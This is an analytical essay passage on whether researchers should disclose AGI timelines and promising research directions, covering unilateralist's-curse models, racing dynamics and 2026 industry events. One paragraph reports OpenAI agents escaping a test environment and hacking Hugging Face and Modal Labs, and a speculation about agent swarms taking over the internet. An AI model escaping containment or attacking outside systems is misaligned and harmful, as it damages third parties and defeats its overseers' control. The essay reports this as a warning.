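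With four people, the threshold cuts the chance that somebody publishes an idea with V* = −1 from 50% to 9%. But good ideas also stay secret more often. An idea with V* = +0.5 remains unpublished 23% of the time, compared with about 1% if everyone acts on their own estimate.

The benefit is even larger for ten people, even though they have never communicated. The chance that a harmful idea gets out falls from 82% to 6%, and the average gain per idea rises from 0.14 to 0.34. One person alone achieves only 0.28. Ten people do better because at least one of them is likely to recognize a very good idea.

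Unfortunately, this works only if all ten are careful. If nine of them publish whenever their estimates are above zero and only the tenth uses the threshold, the chance that the harmful idea gets out falls from 82% to 79%. One careful person can make herself very unlikely to release the idea, but she hardly reduces the chance that someone in the group will.

She may also misjudge the size of the group, because a researcher with a new idea usually can't tell how many others have had it. If all ten believe there are only four of them, they set their thresholds too low, and a harmful idea gets out 21% of the time instead of 6%. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that in real cases people also start from different beliefs and share some of their information, which makes the calculation far more complicated.

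Other people's silence is evidence against publishing an idea only if they had the idea and judged that publishing it would do harm. Some of them may never have had it. An engineer at an AI company may say nothing because her contract forbids it, and her employer may say nothing because the idea is worth a lot of money. A researcher who treats all of this silence as expert advice against publication will be too cautious.

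Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often do the full calculation, partly because they seldom have a number for the value of a disclosure. That seems right, but a rough version is still usable. Someone who thinks publishing would be only slightly better than silence, and who suspects that several equally sensible people have considered the same idea, has good reason to keep quiet. Her case for publishing is much stronger if she would still favour it after learning that nine such people had decided against it.

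### Why careful people would have to act at random

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines this kind of reasoning in a simpler model. It accepts the 2016 result but argues that discussions of the curse often fail to mention that the result applies only to people who act on their own impressions without considering what it would mean if everyone else stayed silent. For people who do consider this, the essay uses a method from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), a study of how jurors vote.

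In this model, publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person receives one private signal, favourable or unfavourable, which is correct with the same probability p. The signals are independent of each other, given whether publication is good or bad. Everyone shares the same goal, and publishing a harmful paper is as bad as failing to publish a good one.

Suppose first that ten researchers each receive a signal that is 75% reliable, and each publishes if and only if her signal is favourable. If one of them receives a favourable signal, her choice matters only if the other nine stay silent, which under this rule means that all nine received unfavourable signals. Her signal cancels one of theirs, leaving eight against publication. Each of those multiplies the odds against it by three, so the odds are 3^8, or 6,561 to 1, and she should keep quiet.

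For a group of N people, the probability that publication is good in this situation is:

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(N − 2))

The answer is exactly one half with two people, because their signals cancel, and always less than one half with three or more. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. Everyone acting on their own signal is therefore not an equilibrium in a group of three or more, because anyone who understood that the others were doing so would stop.

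Universal silence doesn't work either. If the others stay silent whatever their signals are, a researcher learns nothing from their silence. If her own signal is favourable, she is 75% confident that publication is good, so she should publish. She should therefore act on her signal if everyone else ignores theirs, but not if everyone else acts on theirs.

In the equilibrium that the essay works out, people with unfavourable signals stay silent and people with favourable ones publish with some probability r. A given person is then silent with probability 1 − pr if publication would be good, and with probability 1 − (1 − p)r if it would be bad. Silence is slightly more likely in the bad case, so it is weak evidence against publication. The right r makes the silence of the other N − 1 people exactly as strong as one favourable signal:

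((1 − (1 − p)r) / (1 − pr))^(N − 1) = p/(1 − p)

For 15 people with 75% accuracy, the right-hand side is 3. Its fourteenth root is about 1.082, which gives r = 0.145. So each person with a favourable signal should publish about 15% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues had made a similar point in a note to their 2013 version. In their example, each person sees a red or a green light, and green is right only 75% of the time. The group does better if people who see green sometimes hold back, and they should hold back more often in larger groups.

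The results are better than for people who simply follow their signals, but they are not very good. If all 15 publish on any favourable signal, a harmful paper appears 99% of the time. In the random equilibrium it appears 43% of the time, while a good paper stays unpublished 18% of the time. Enlarging the group hardly changes this, because each person becomes less likely to publish as the number of people grows. In a very large group, the two probabilities approach these limits:

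Harmful paper published: 1 − ((1 − p)/p)^((1 − p)/(2p − 1))

Good paper unpublished: ((1 − p)/p)^(p/(2p − 1))

At 75% accuracy they are 42% and 19%. They fall to 24% and 8% at 90% accuracy, and rise to 56% and 30% at 60%.

The stakes matter just as much. If publishing a harmful paper is twice as bad as missing a good one, and each person judges papers with 75% accuracy, a very large group publishes a harmful paper only 18% of the time but misses a good one 54% of the time. If it is three times as bad, nobody publishes. Anyone who thinks a race to AGI could end in catastrophe would probably put the ratio much higher than three, and then a judgment with only 75% accuracy could never justify publication.

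Careful people did very well in the threshold model but only moderately well in this one. In the threshold model, a person can receive very strong evidence, such as an estimate far above zero, and can wait for it before she publishes. Here every favourable signal is equally weak, so the only way to be more careful is to hold back at random. Disclosure decisions about AGI seem closer to this second model, because a researcher may have excellent evidence that her method works but is likely to have only weak evidence about whether disclosing it would benefit the world.

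Feddersen and Pesendorfer found much the same problem in juries that must be unanimous to convict. One juror can prevent a conviction, just as one researcher can end a secret. A juror who privately believes that the defendant is innocent may reason that her vote matters only if all the others vote guilty, conclude that they must know something she doesn't, and vote guilty herself. As a result, unanimous juries may often convict the innocent and acquit the guilty, and a larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent person.

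Some people do seem to think this way. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put subjects in groups of three or six to make a jury-like decision. When conviction required unanimity, a large fraction voted to convict even though their own information pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes well but was less accurate for group decisions. The LessWrong essay also cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues of federal auctions in which companies bid very rationally.

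Neither finding transfers easily to AGI. The experimenters fixed the size of each group and the rule it voted by, and a company that bids in many auctions has many chances to learn from its mistakes. A researcher may have to decide whether to disclose an insight about AGI only once in her career, without knowing how many others face the same decision.

Random publication is also strange advice, because a researcher gains nothing by following it when everyone else does. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if identical people can't communicate, the best strategy for all of them to share is an equilibrium, so none of them can improve on it alone. He also proved that if this strategy is random, any one of them can change her probabilities without affecting the expected result. If the other 14 publish at the right rate, a researcher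 with a favourable signal can expect to do equally well whether she publishes or stays silent. But the group does badly if many researchers abandon the 15% rate.

Armstrong adds that the group could plausibly do better if its members had different roles. This is true in the LessWrong model, where fifteen people who randomise correctly make the wrong decision about 30% of the time. If 14 of them always stayed silent and the fifteenth acted on her own signal, they would be wrong only 25% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. The researchers would have to find each other before they could arrange either of these.

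## Saying that AGI is near

A claim that AGI is near gives listeners nothing to build, so the argument for keeping quiet depends on what they would do if they believed it. The argument has four premises:

1. A credible claim that AGI is near makes racing look more rewarding to some companies, investors or states.
2. Those actors would not have believed it as soon without such claims.
3. The added racing costs more than the warning gains.
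4. This particular speaker's silence would change what they learn.

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. For example, events might have convinced the listeners anyway, or other people might tell them the same thing. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true, and the premises were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only 24%. A small chance of speeding up a catastrophic race could still be a good reason for silence, but the worry about racing isn't enough by itself to decide whether to speak.

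### Why a date can encourage racing

The value of winning a race depends partly on when the prize arrives. An investor who discounts future money by 10% a year would value a trillion dollars in 20 years at about $150 billion today, and the same sum in two years at about $830 billion. Expecting AGI in two years instead of 20 can therefore justify spending over five times as much, even if the investor's opinion of AGI is otherwise unchanged.

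What listeners think AGI would do matters at least as much as when they think it will arrive. In "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that AGI would give its owner "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". In "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", and they decide that they must keep going or lose to China. In one of the scenario's two endings, a slowdown leads to AGI that does enormous good, and in the other, a race ends in the death of nearly everyone. The second ending is a reason not to race, but an official who doubts it and still believes that a six-month lead could be decisive has a reason to race.

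*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) quotes both works to attack them. Lindsay, who studies international security at Georgia Tech, calls Aschenbrenner's essay popular and thinks that "AI 2027" captures fears widely shared among defence intellectuals. If those fears were already common, the scenario may have expressed them more than it spread them. Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, so the two works don't persuade everyone who reads them. His essay is decent evidence that the claims reached people who study war professionally, but he names no official or company that changed a decision because of either work.

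A claim that AGI is near could also discourage competitors. Willison quotes an October 2022 email in which Altman told OpenAI's board that a move he was describing would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. If one company seems about to win, a start-up may be unable to raise the money to compete. This probably works less well on governments, or on companies as rich as Google, because they may feel that they can't let a rival win. A general forecast that AGI is near also doesn't show who is ahead.

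The claim that AGI is near may make listeners who think it is dangerous want to slow down, but it can also support an argument for speeding up. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that world-transforming AI could be two years away. According to Semafor, he argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Readers who favor speed can quote the first half of that argument. Amodei called for slower development that September, but Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that a race requires, advised "Run as fast as you can", as Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports.

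Claims that AGI is near therefore probably make racing look better to some people and worse to others. The argument for silence depends only on the first group existing, but the size of that group matters when weighing the harms and benefits.

### What Altman said about Yudkowsky

The best-known evidence that warnings about AGI drew people into building it is a tweet by Sam Altman about Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and spent more than two decades warning that powerful AI would probably kill everyone (TIME, 2023). On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman added that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had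 been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he is well placed to know why it exists. He also had a motive to tease Yudkowsky. Smoking Robot presents the tweet as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had more or less blamed Altman and his contemporaries for the coming end of humanity. Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, and a press article reposted in digitalwalaindia's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) notes that one could read this as trolling. But the tweet gives three specific examples, which a joke wouldn't need, and the claim about OpenAI's founding would be an odd thing to invent.

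Even if Altman was entirely sincere, his tweet is weak support for staying silent about when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky warned mostly about what AGI would do, whenever it came. Helping a company raise money may also involve more than talking about AGI, such as introducing its founders to investors. And Altman can't know what would have happened without Yudkowsky. His co-founder Greg Brockman credits Turing's paper, so Yudkowsky was not the only influence on the people who started OpenAI.

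The AI Now Institute, a research organisation very critical of the AI industry, agrees with Altman on this point. It argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. It calls this a Streisand effect, in which opposing something makes more people notice it. This is an interpretation of recent history, and the institute doesn't measure how much attention or money the warnings attracted.

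Testimony like Altman's can show that a claim influenced somebody. To measure how much influence it had, a researcher would have to compare spending or hiring before and after the claim, and separate its effect from that of new products released around the same time. The order of events is also easy to misread. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Fortune released an interview in which Altman announced that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Altman had given the interview on Friday, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the publication dates make his announcement look like a response to the essay.

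In the 1980s the Reagan administration put a billion dollars into the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in the hope of new military abilities and partly for fear of Japanese dominance in AI. The AI Now Institute describes the programme as a failure even by its own standards. The main harm was wasted money. A government can evidently join a race decades before the technology is ready, though the institute doesn't trace the decision to any particular forecast.

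### Whether events would have convinced them anyway

Developers and governments learn a lot by watching what AI does. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT probably did more to start the current race than any forecast. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws called such behaviour "a warning shot to us all" and urged the companies to pace development together.

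Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, attributes his change of mind to the Hugging Face attack and to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He had been hearing other people's forecasts for years, but he doesn't give any of them as a reason.

But people can draw different conclusions from the same event. Amodei admits that the attack is easy to dismiss, because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He was alarmed because he extrapolated that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet. Someone who had never heard a warning about AGI might have seen only an embarrassing security failure.

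Claims that AGI is near also matter more when there is little other evidence. If Altman is right about DeepMind, Yudkowsky helped it when believing in AGI was well outside respectable opinion and there was no product that could have changed an investor's mind. A rival developer in late 2026 can judge from its own models. So the premise that actors would have taken longer to believe in AGI without such claims is quite plausible for the years before ChatGPT, but much less so now.

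### What a warning gains and costs

The best reason to say that AGI is near is that nobody can prepare for it until they hear it may be coming. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If laws take years to pass, officials who wait until everyone can see AGI coming will act too late. Warnings do sometimes reach officials. Yudkowsky told TIME that in 2023 he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but his article calling for a halt to AI development came up at a White House press briefing.

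The results have been modest so far. On 29 September 2026, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed an accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. Eleven weeks is a very short time in which to pass a law, but it is a substantial part of the 6 to 12 months in his warning.

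Many critics think that claims that AGI is near mostly serve the industry. The AI Now Institute argues that companies center their pitch to investors on the approach of AGI, and that the resulting spending on computing power keeps a few large firms dominant. Lindsay adds that the firms asking for safety rules would benefit if those rules hampered smaller rivals. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" for the same reason. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’* that Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" shortly before Anthropic's share sale. Critics can also point to Anthropic's leaked prospectus, which, according to Basu, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

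Companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks, so the warning in the prospectus may partly be a legal precaution. The commercial explanation also fits a chief executive who talks up AGI to investors much better than it fits an employee who gives up her job to criticise the company. And a claim can be true even if the speaker profits from it.

If the critics are right that these claims attract investment, however, the claims do speed up the race. People who think AGI is nowhere near have thus made some of the better arguments against saying that it is near.

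Such claims are also often wrong. In January 2025 a rumour that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI spread so widely that Altman told fans to lower their expectations (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Progress since then has made that view much harder to hold. But a forecaster who names a year and is wrong, even by only a few years, will find it harder to persuade anyone the next time.

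If someone says "AGI is near" without mentioning the uncertainty, officials who understand probabilities will notice the overconfidence, and they may be the most important people to convince. Leaving out the uncertainty is tempting because many listeners will hear "there's a good chance that AGI is near" as "AGI is near" anyway.

A rough formula brings these considerations together. Let p be the probability that AGI really is near, B the good that the warning does if it is, R the harm from added racing, and C the loss of credibility if it isn't. Listeners race because of what they believe, so R applies whether or not the claim is true. Speaking does more good than harm if:

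pB > R + (1 − p)C

Suppose that R and C are both 1. If B is 5, the speaker should warn people if she thinks the chance that AGI is near is above one third. If B is only 2, she needs to be more than two-thirds confident. This treats the harm from racing as the same whether or not AGI is near, although a race towards something decades away would probably do less damage.

The most disputed quantity is probably B, which depends on whether anyone can use the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. Now that they can learn from current models, he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument suggests that early warnings were less valuable for research, but governments would have needed them to have laws ready by now. On balance, the claim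 that the harm from racing outweighs the benefit of warning is too uncertain to support a general rule of silence.

### The letter and the essays of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that progress might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

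Strictly, this claim is about automated research, not AGI, but anyone who expects such research to lead quickly to AGI will take it to mean that AGI is near.

The letter revealed who believed the claim and was willing to say so publicly, but it contained very little new information about the technology. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. thezvi's newsletter article *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count of 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff, going by employee numbers on LinkedIn. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, or been cautious, busy or unaware of the letter.

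The drafters seem to have accepted vague wording to get more signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's misbehaving models or the replacement of humanity. The newsletter agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous, but defends it because it let people who disagree about the size of the danger sign the same letter. A blunter letter would have been a clearer warning, but fewer people would have signed it.

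Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of "AI 2027", revised his published probabilities after the letter appeared, and the newsletter describes him as substantially more optimistic that the world will choose wisely. He stressed that the numbers were guesses and also reflected other evidence from the previous two months. His revision is weak evidence that saying AGI is near can make people expect cooperation, if enough competitors say it together.

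Amodei's September essay went further than the letter. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. This is a useful warning for governments, but also a sign to competitors that automating research speeds up progress. Amodei noted that his company and others had already described this, so the essay created mostly an attention hazard.

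Within nine hours of the essay's publication, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis had all backed its direction. None of the three committed to anything in their messages, and Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic did commit to one step, giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Berkowitz also points out that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei concedes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, which would otherwise overtake them, so someone could accept everything he wrote about the danger and still decide to race to build AGI.

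By the end of November, Anthropic had put back its release schedule and delayed the training of its next model by six weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that included limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also acknowledged a problem with his company's strategy. Leading gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Rivals can see how good its released models are whether or not he writes essays about them, so his silence would hide much less than it might seem to.

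### What one more claim can add

The public has now heard the warning many times. In October 2025, over 50,000 people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The signers included five Nobel laureates, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman published a memo arguing for shared limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. A competitor who has ignored all this, or has already acted on it, won't change plans because another researcher posts her forecast.

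For most general forecasts, the speaker's silence would change almost nothing, so the argument for silence fails. The benefits of speaking are small for the same reason. Exceptions include forecasts by a prominent sceptic who has changed his mind, or by an official in a country where few people discuss AGI. If a senior Chinese official announced that AGI was two years away, the announcement could greatly affect both Chinese and American policy.

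Specific evidence from an insider can shift a listener's estimate more than many opinions can. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within two years. Company leaders often announce that AGI is near, and they might do so almost as readily if it weren't. If such an announcement is only 1.2 times as likely when AGI is near as when it isn't, the listener's estimate should rise to about 55%. If an engineer then publishes test results that are ten times as likely when AGI is near, the estimate should rise to about 92%.

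The insiders who attracted the most attention in September 2026 offered little evidence of this kind. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Joe Benton, who worked on safety there, resigned the same week and described companies trapped in a race. According to Choe (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*, Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, thinks Coxon's departure spurred the industry into action after years of growing concern. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Giving up a good job is a sign of sincerity that a chief executive with shares to sell can't easily match, but it gives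 outsiders little evidence about how close AGI is.

A late November report by Madison Mills of Axios was more informative. It found that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. VandeHei and Allen write that Amodei confirmed some of this. An official who reads the report knows which models to ask about. A competitor learns that the unreleased models are probably very capable, which may be a reason to hurry, but not how to build them.

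The argument for silence is therefore strongest for the insider, whose warning would also be the most useful. Her evidence is credible, nobody else may be able to supply it, and competitors would take it as seriously as governments would. She can reduce this conflict by choosing what to disclose and to whom. An official or outside evaluator needs to know what the model did, how reliably it did it, and how soon the company expects a stronger one, but she can usually leave out hints about the method. If she told them privately, the people who can intervene would get most of the warning, and competitors would not get the same reason to race. This works only if she can tell them without losing her job and they act on what she says.

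## Saying that a research direction is promising

An insider can usually warn officials about AGI without explaining how her company is trying to build it. Someone who says that a research direction is promising can't leave out the sensitive part in the same way, because the claim only tells people where to look. How much it helps a developer depends on what he would have tried anyway and how many things he can try at once.

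### How a hint shortens a search

Suppose a developer has 50 ideas for giving AI models a lasting memory. Exactly one works, each seems equally likely to be the one, and each takes a month to test. If he tests them one at a time, he needs 25.5 months on average to find it. Then a respected researcher remarks that the answer lies in a family of methods that includes only five of the 50. If she is right, he needs only 3 months on average, so her remark saves him an average of 22.5 months, although it contains no technical details and every idea was already on his list.

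A developer who can run ten tests at once gets through the whole list in five rounds, and needs 3 months on average. The hint reduces this to 1 month, so it saves him only 2 months.

| Tests at once | Average search without the hint | Average search with the hint | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 months | 3 months | 22.5 months |
| 5 | 5.5 months | 1 month | 4.5 months |
| 10 | 3 months | 1 month | 2 months |
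| 50 | 1 month | 1 month | None |

So a hint saves the most time for developers with the least computing power, which helps them catch up. But it also cuts the bigger developer's tests from 30 to five on average, and he can use the other 25 to look for something else. AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

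A hint can be useful even if it is probably wrong. If the right idea isn't among the five, the developer who tests one idea at a time wastes 5 months and then needs another 23 on average. With a hint that has an even chance of being right, his search takes 15.5 months on average, which is 10 months less than without it. The hint becomes worthless only when its chance of being right falls to 10%, the same as for five ideas picked at random. Many claims that a direction is promising may be close to that. Researchers like their own methods, and if each of the 50 ideas has an enthusiast, the developer learns very little from hearing one of them.

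He can also learn from a competitor who reveals only that the problem is solvable. Suppose each test costs $1 million and a working method would be worth $50 million. If he thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that one of his 50 ideas works, testing them until one does would cost about $45 million on average, for an average return of $10 million, so he doesn't start. Then the competitor announces a model with a lasting memory, without saying how it works. If he is now sure that one of his ideas is right, he can expect to find it for $25.5 million, which makes the search worth the money.

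In a real search, a failed test often rules out several similar ideas, so 25.5 months is probably too long and the hint saves less time than the table shows. But a real list can also be much longer than 50 ideas, and the right idea may not be on it.

### When AI systems choose the experiments

AI systems now do some of the searching. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well they do it on eight AI research problems. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while another AI agent, the same in every run, writes the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as those experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to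 4.37). This ratio has doubled about every three months among leading models since December 2025.

If AI sped up the search for a lasting memory by the same ratio, testing the ideas one at a time would take about 11 months without the hint and 1.3 months with it, so the hint would save about 10 months instead of 22.5. After two more doublings, it would save less than two and a half months. Keeping quiet about hints would then matter much less.

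However, TasteVal gives the model a problem to work on, so it doesn't test whether the model can pick a problem worth solving. Saying that a direction is promising supplies that choice. Some evidence suggests that AI systems are worse at choosing problems than at working on them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. The test had only 92 pairs, Anthropic has since released better models, and the researchers' preferences may be wrong. But if AI systems are much better at following a direction than at choosing one, a good hint from a person could become more valuable, because the AI can exploit it so quickly.

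TasteVal also suggests what kind of hint would help. Jaffe and Sherburn had 540 of the models' submissions labelled for originality, and none contained a component absent from the published literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the short time limit may be partly responsible. Most of the human submissions, and most of those from the more efficient runs, combined published methods. If progress often comes from such combinations, someone who points out a neglected paper may give a developer the part they were missing, which makes attention hazards more realistic.

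A model that can predict which ideas will fail can also shorten the list of ideas to try for itself. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random noise. Choosing experiments is harder when success is difficult to measure, as it probably is for many ideas about AGI. On four of the problems, hiding the scoring method roughly halved the models' efficiency, though with so few problems this could be chance.

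Perhaps the biggest change is that more people can follow up a hint. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for one by a human expert. If an idea needs only one chip to test, thousands of people who could never have hired an expert can now try it.

### Whether to withhold almost everything

Some people who fear that AGI will be catastrophic think researchers should keep nearly all their insights about AI private, including most of their safety research. They argue that far more people, with far more money, are trying to make AI more capable than are working on alignment, the problem of getting it to do what people want, so almost anything published will help developers more. They think a finding should be published only if it would help alignment more than it helps developers.

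They also want people to avoid drawing attention to ideas that are already public. They think even calling a method frightening draws attention to it, because the warning tells developers that the method is powerful.

One reply is that a simple idea has almost certainly occurred to many other people. Suppose 1,000 researchers work in an area, and each independently has a 1% chance of having thought of a certain trick. The chance that none of them has thought of it is about 1 in 23,000. But if each researcher's chance is only 1 in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that nobody has. The two sides can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how obvious the trick is. People outside the leading companies are likely to overestimate how original their ideas are, because those companies keep so much secret.

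The reply works better against idea hazards than against attention hazards. In the 50-idea example, the developer had already thought of every idea and still gained 22.5 months from learning where to look. Supporters of secrecy can also say that the insight needn't be unique, as long as some developers have overlooked it or haven't taken it seriously.

A better reply is that developers hear about promising ideas every day and ignore nearly all of them. Most of the ideas fail, and a developer will seldom fund one without good experimental evidence or the backing of someone they respect. If so, an unknown researcher can speculate about AGI on a forum without doing much harm. But even some critics of secrecy think a researcher should consider not publishing if she has tested a method in a medium-sized experiment and found that it makes training much cheaper.

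Critics also point out that there are few safety researchers. Suppose developers outnumber them ten to one and everyone is equally able. If all the safety researchers switched to making AI more capable, they would speed up that work by about 10% at most, and the accidental help from their safety papers must be far less than that. If ending publication halved the speed of safety research, the harm would far outweigh the benefit. This argument is persuasive about typical papers, but a few ideas account for much of the progress in AI. Supporters of secrecy cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a popular product. Critics doubt that it made such products arrive much sooner.

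The case for withholding an insight depends on how rare it is, how soon others would find it, and who can use it. A rule that covers nearly all insights does not account for these differences.

How long others would take without the hint limits the harm it can do. If rivals would have a working method within a year without the hint, but within four months of hearing it, the hint brings the method forward by eight months. This limit may be falling as AI speeds up research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from an investigation by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. If its rivals have similar help, a discovery they would have made in a year may now take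 them only six months.

Whether developers can use a hint depends partly on their computing power. Many methods help a lot only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A small developer that tested this design only in a small run might well give up on it. A credible statement that it works at large scale would therefore be most useful to the few companies that can train at that scale, and would save them an expensive experiment.

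### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in May 2020. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier used GPT-3 and eight similar models to study how large language models spread. He found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, and that Meta was the first to replicate GPT-3 itself, after 23 months.

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but they seemed to lack the insight that such models were so useful and that making them bigger improved them so predictably.

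*Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) notes that excitement about GPT-3 increased massively only after people began posting demonstrations on Twitter, when the GPT-3 paper was already public. If the excitement changed what developers did, this would be an example of an attention hazard, but Cottier isn't sure that it did. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months. He couldn't separate the effect of the publicity from that of the paper or of inside information.

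Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Gopher's seven months therefore show how quickly a company can finish something it has already started and now believes in, rather than how long it takes to copy an idea.

Technical details mattered more to developers with less money. OpenAI didn't release the software it had used to train GPT-3, so researchers at Nvidia had to spend time writing their own. Nvidia published its code, and Meta and several others used it. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 cost $49 million in computing power, including failed attempts, and that Meta's replica cost $6 million, thanks partly to better chips and partly to published methods and software. Even so, he was 85% confident that every comparable model built in those two years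 had involved a technology company with more than $10 million behind it. Universities that became interested because of the publicity still couldn't afford the chips.

Cottier's ranking is his own judgment about a handful of models, and every AI company already knows the insight that mattered in 2020, that larger models are better. But the study is good evidence that a general idea can matter more than the details when the people hearing it have a lot of money and aren't yet convinced.

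### How quickly rivals catch up now

Reasoning models are a more recent case. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* explains that the improvement came from a major innovation in training methods, without much more training compute. Rivals could see that the method worked, but OpenAI didn't publish the details.

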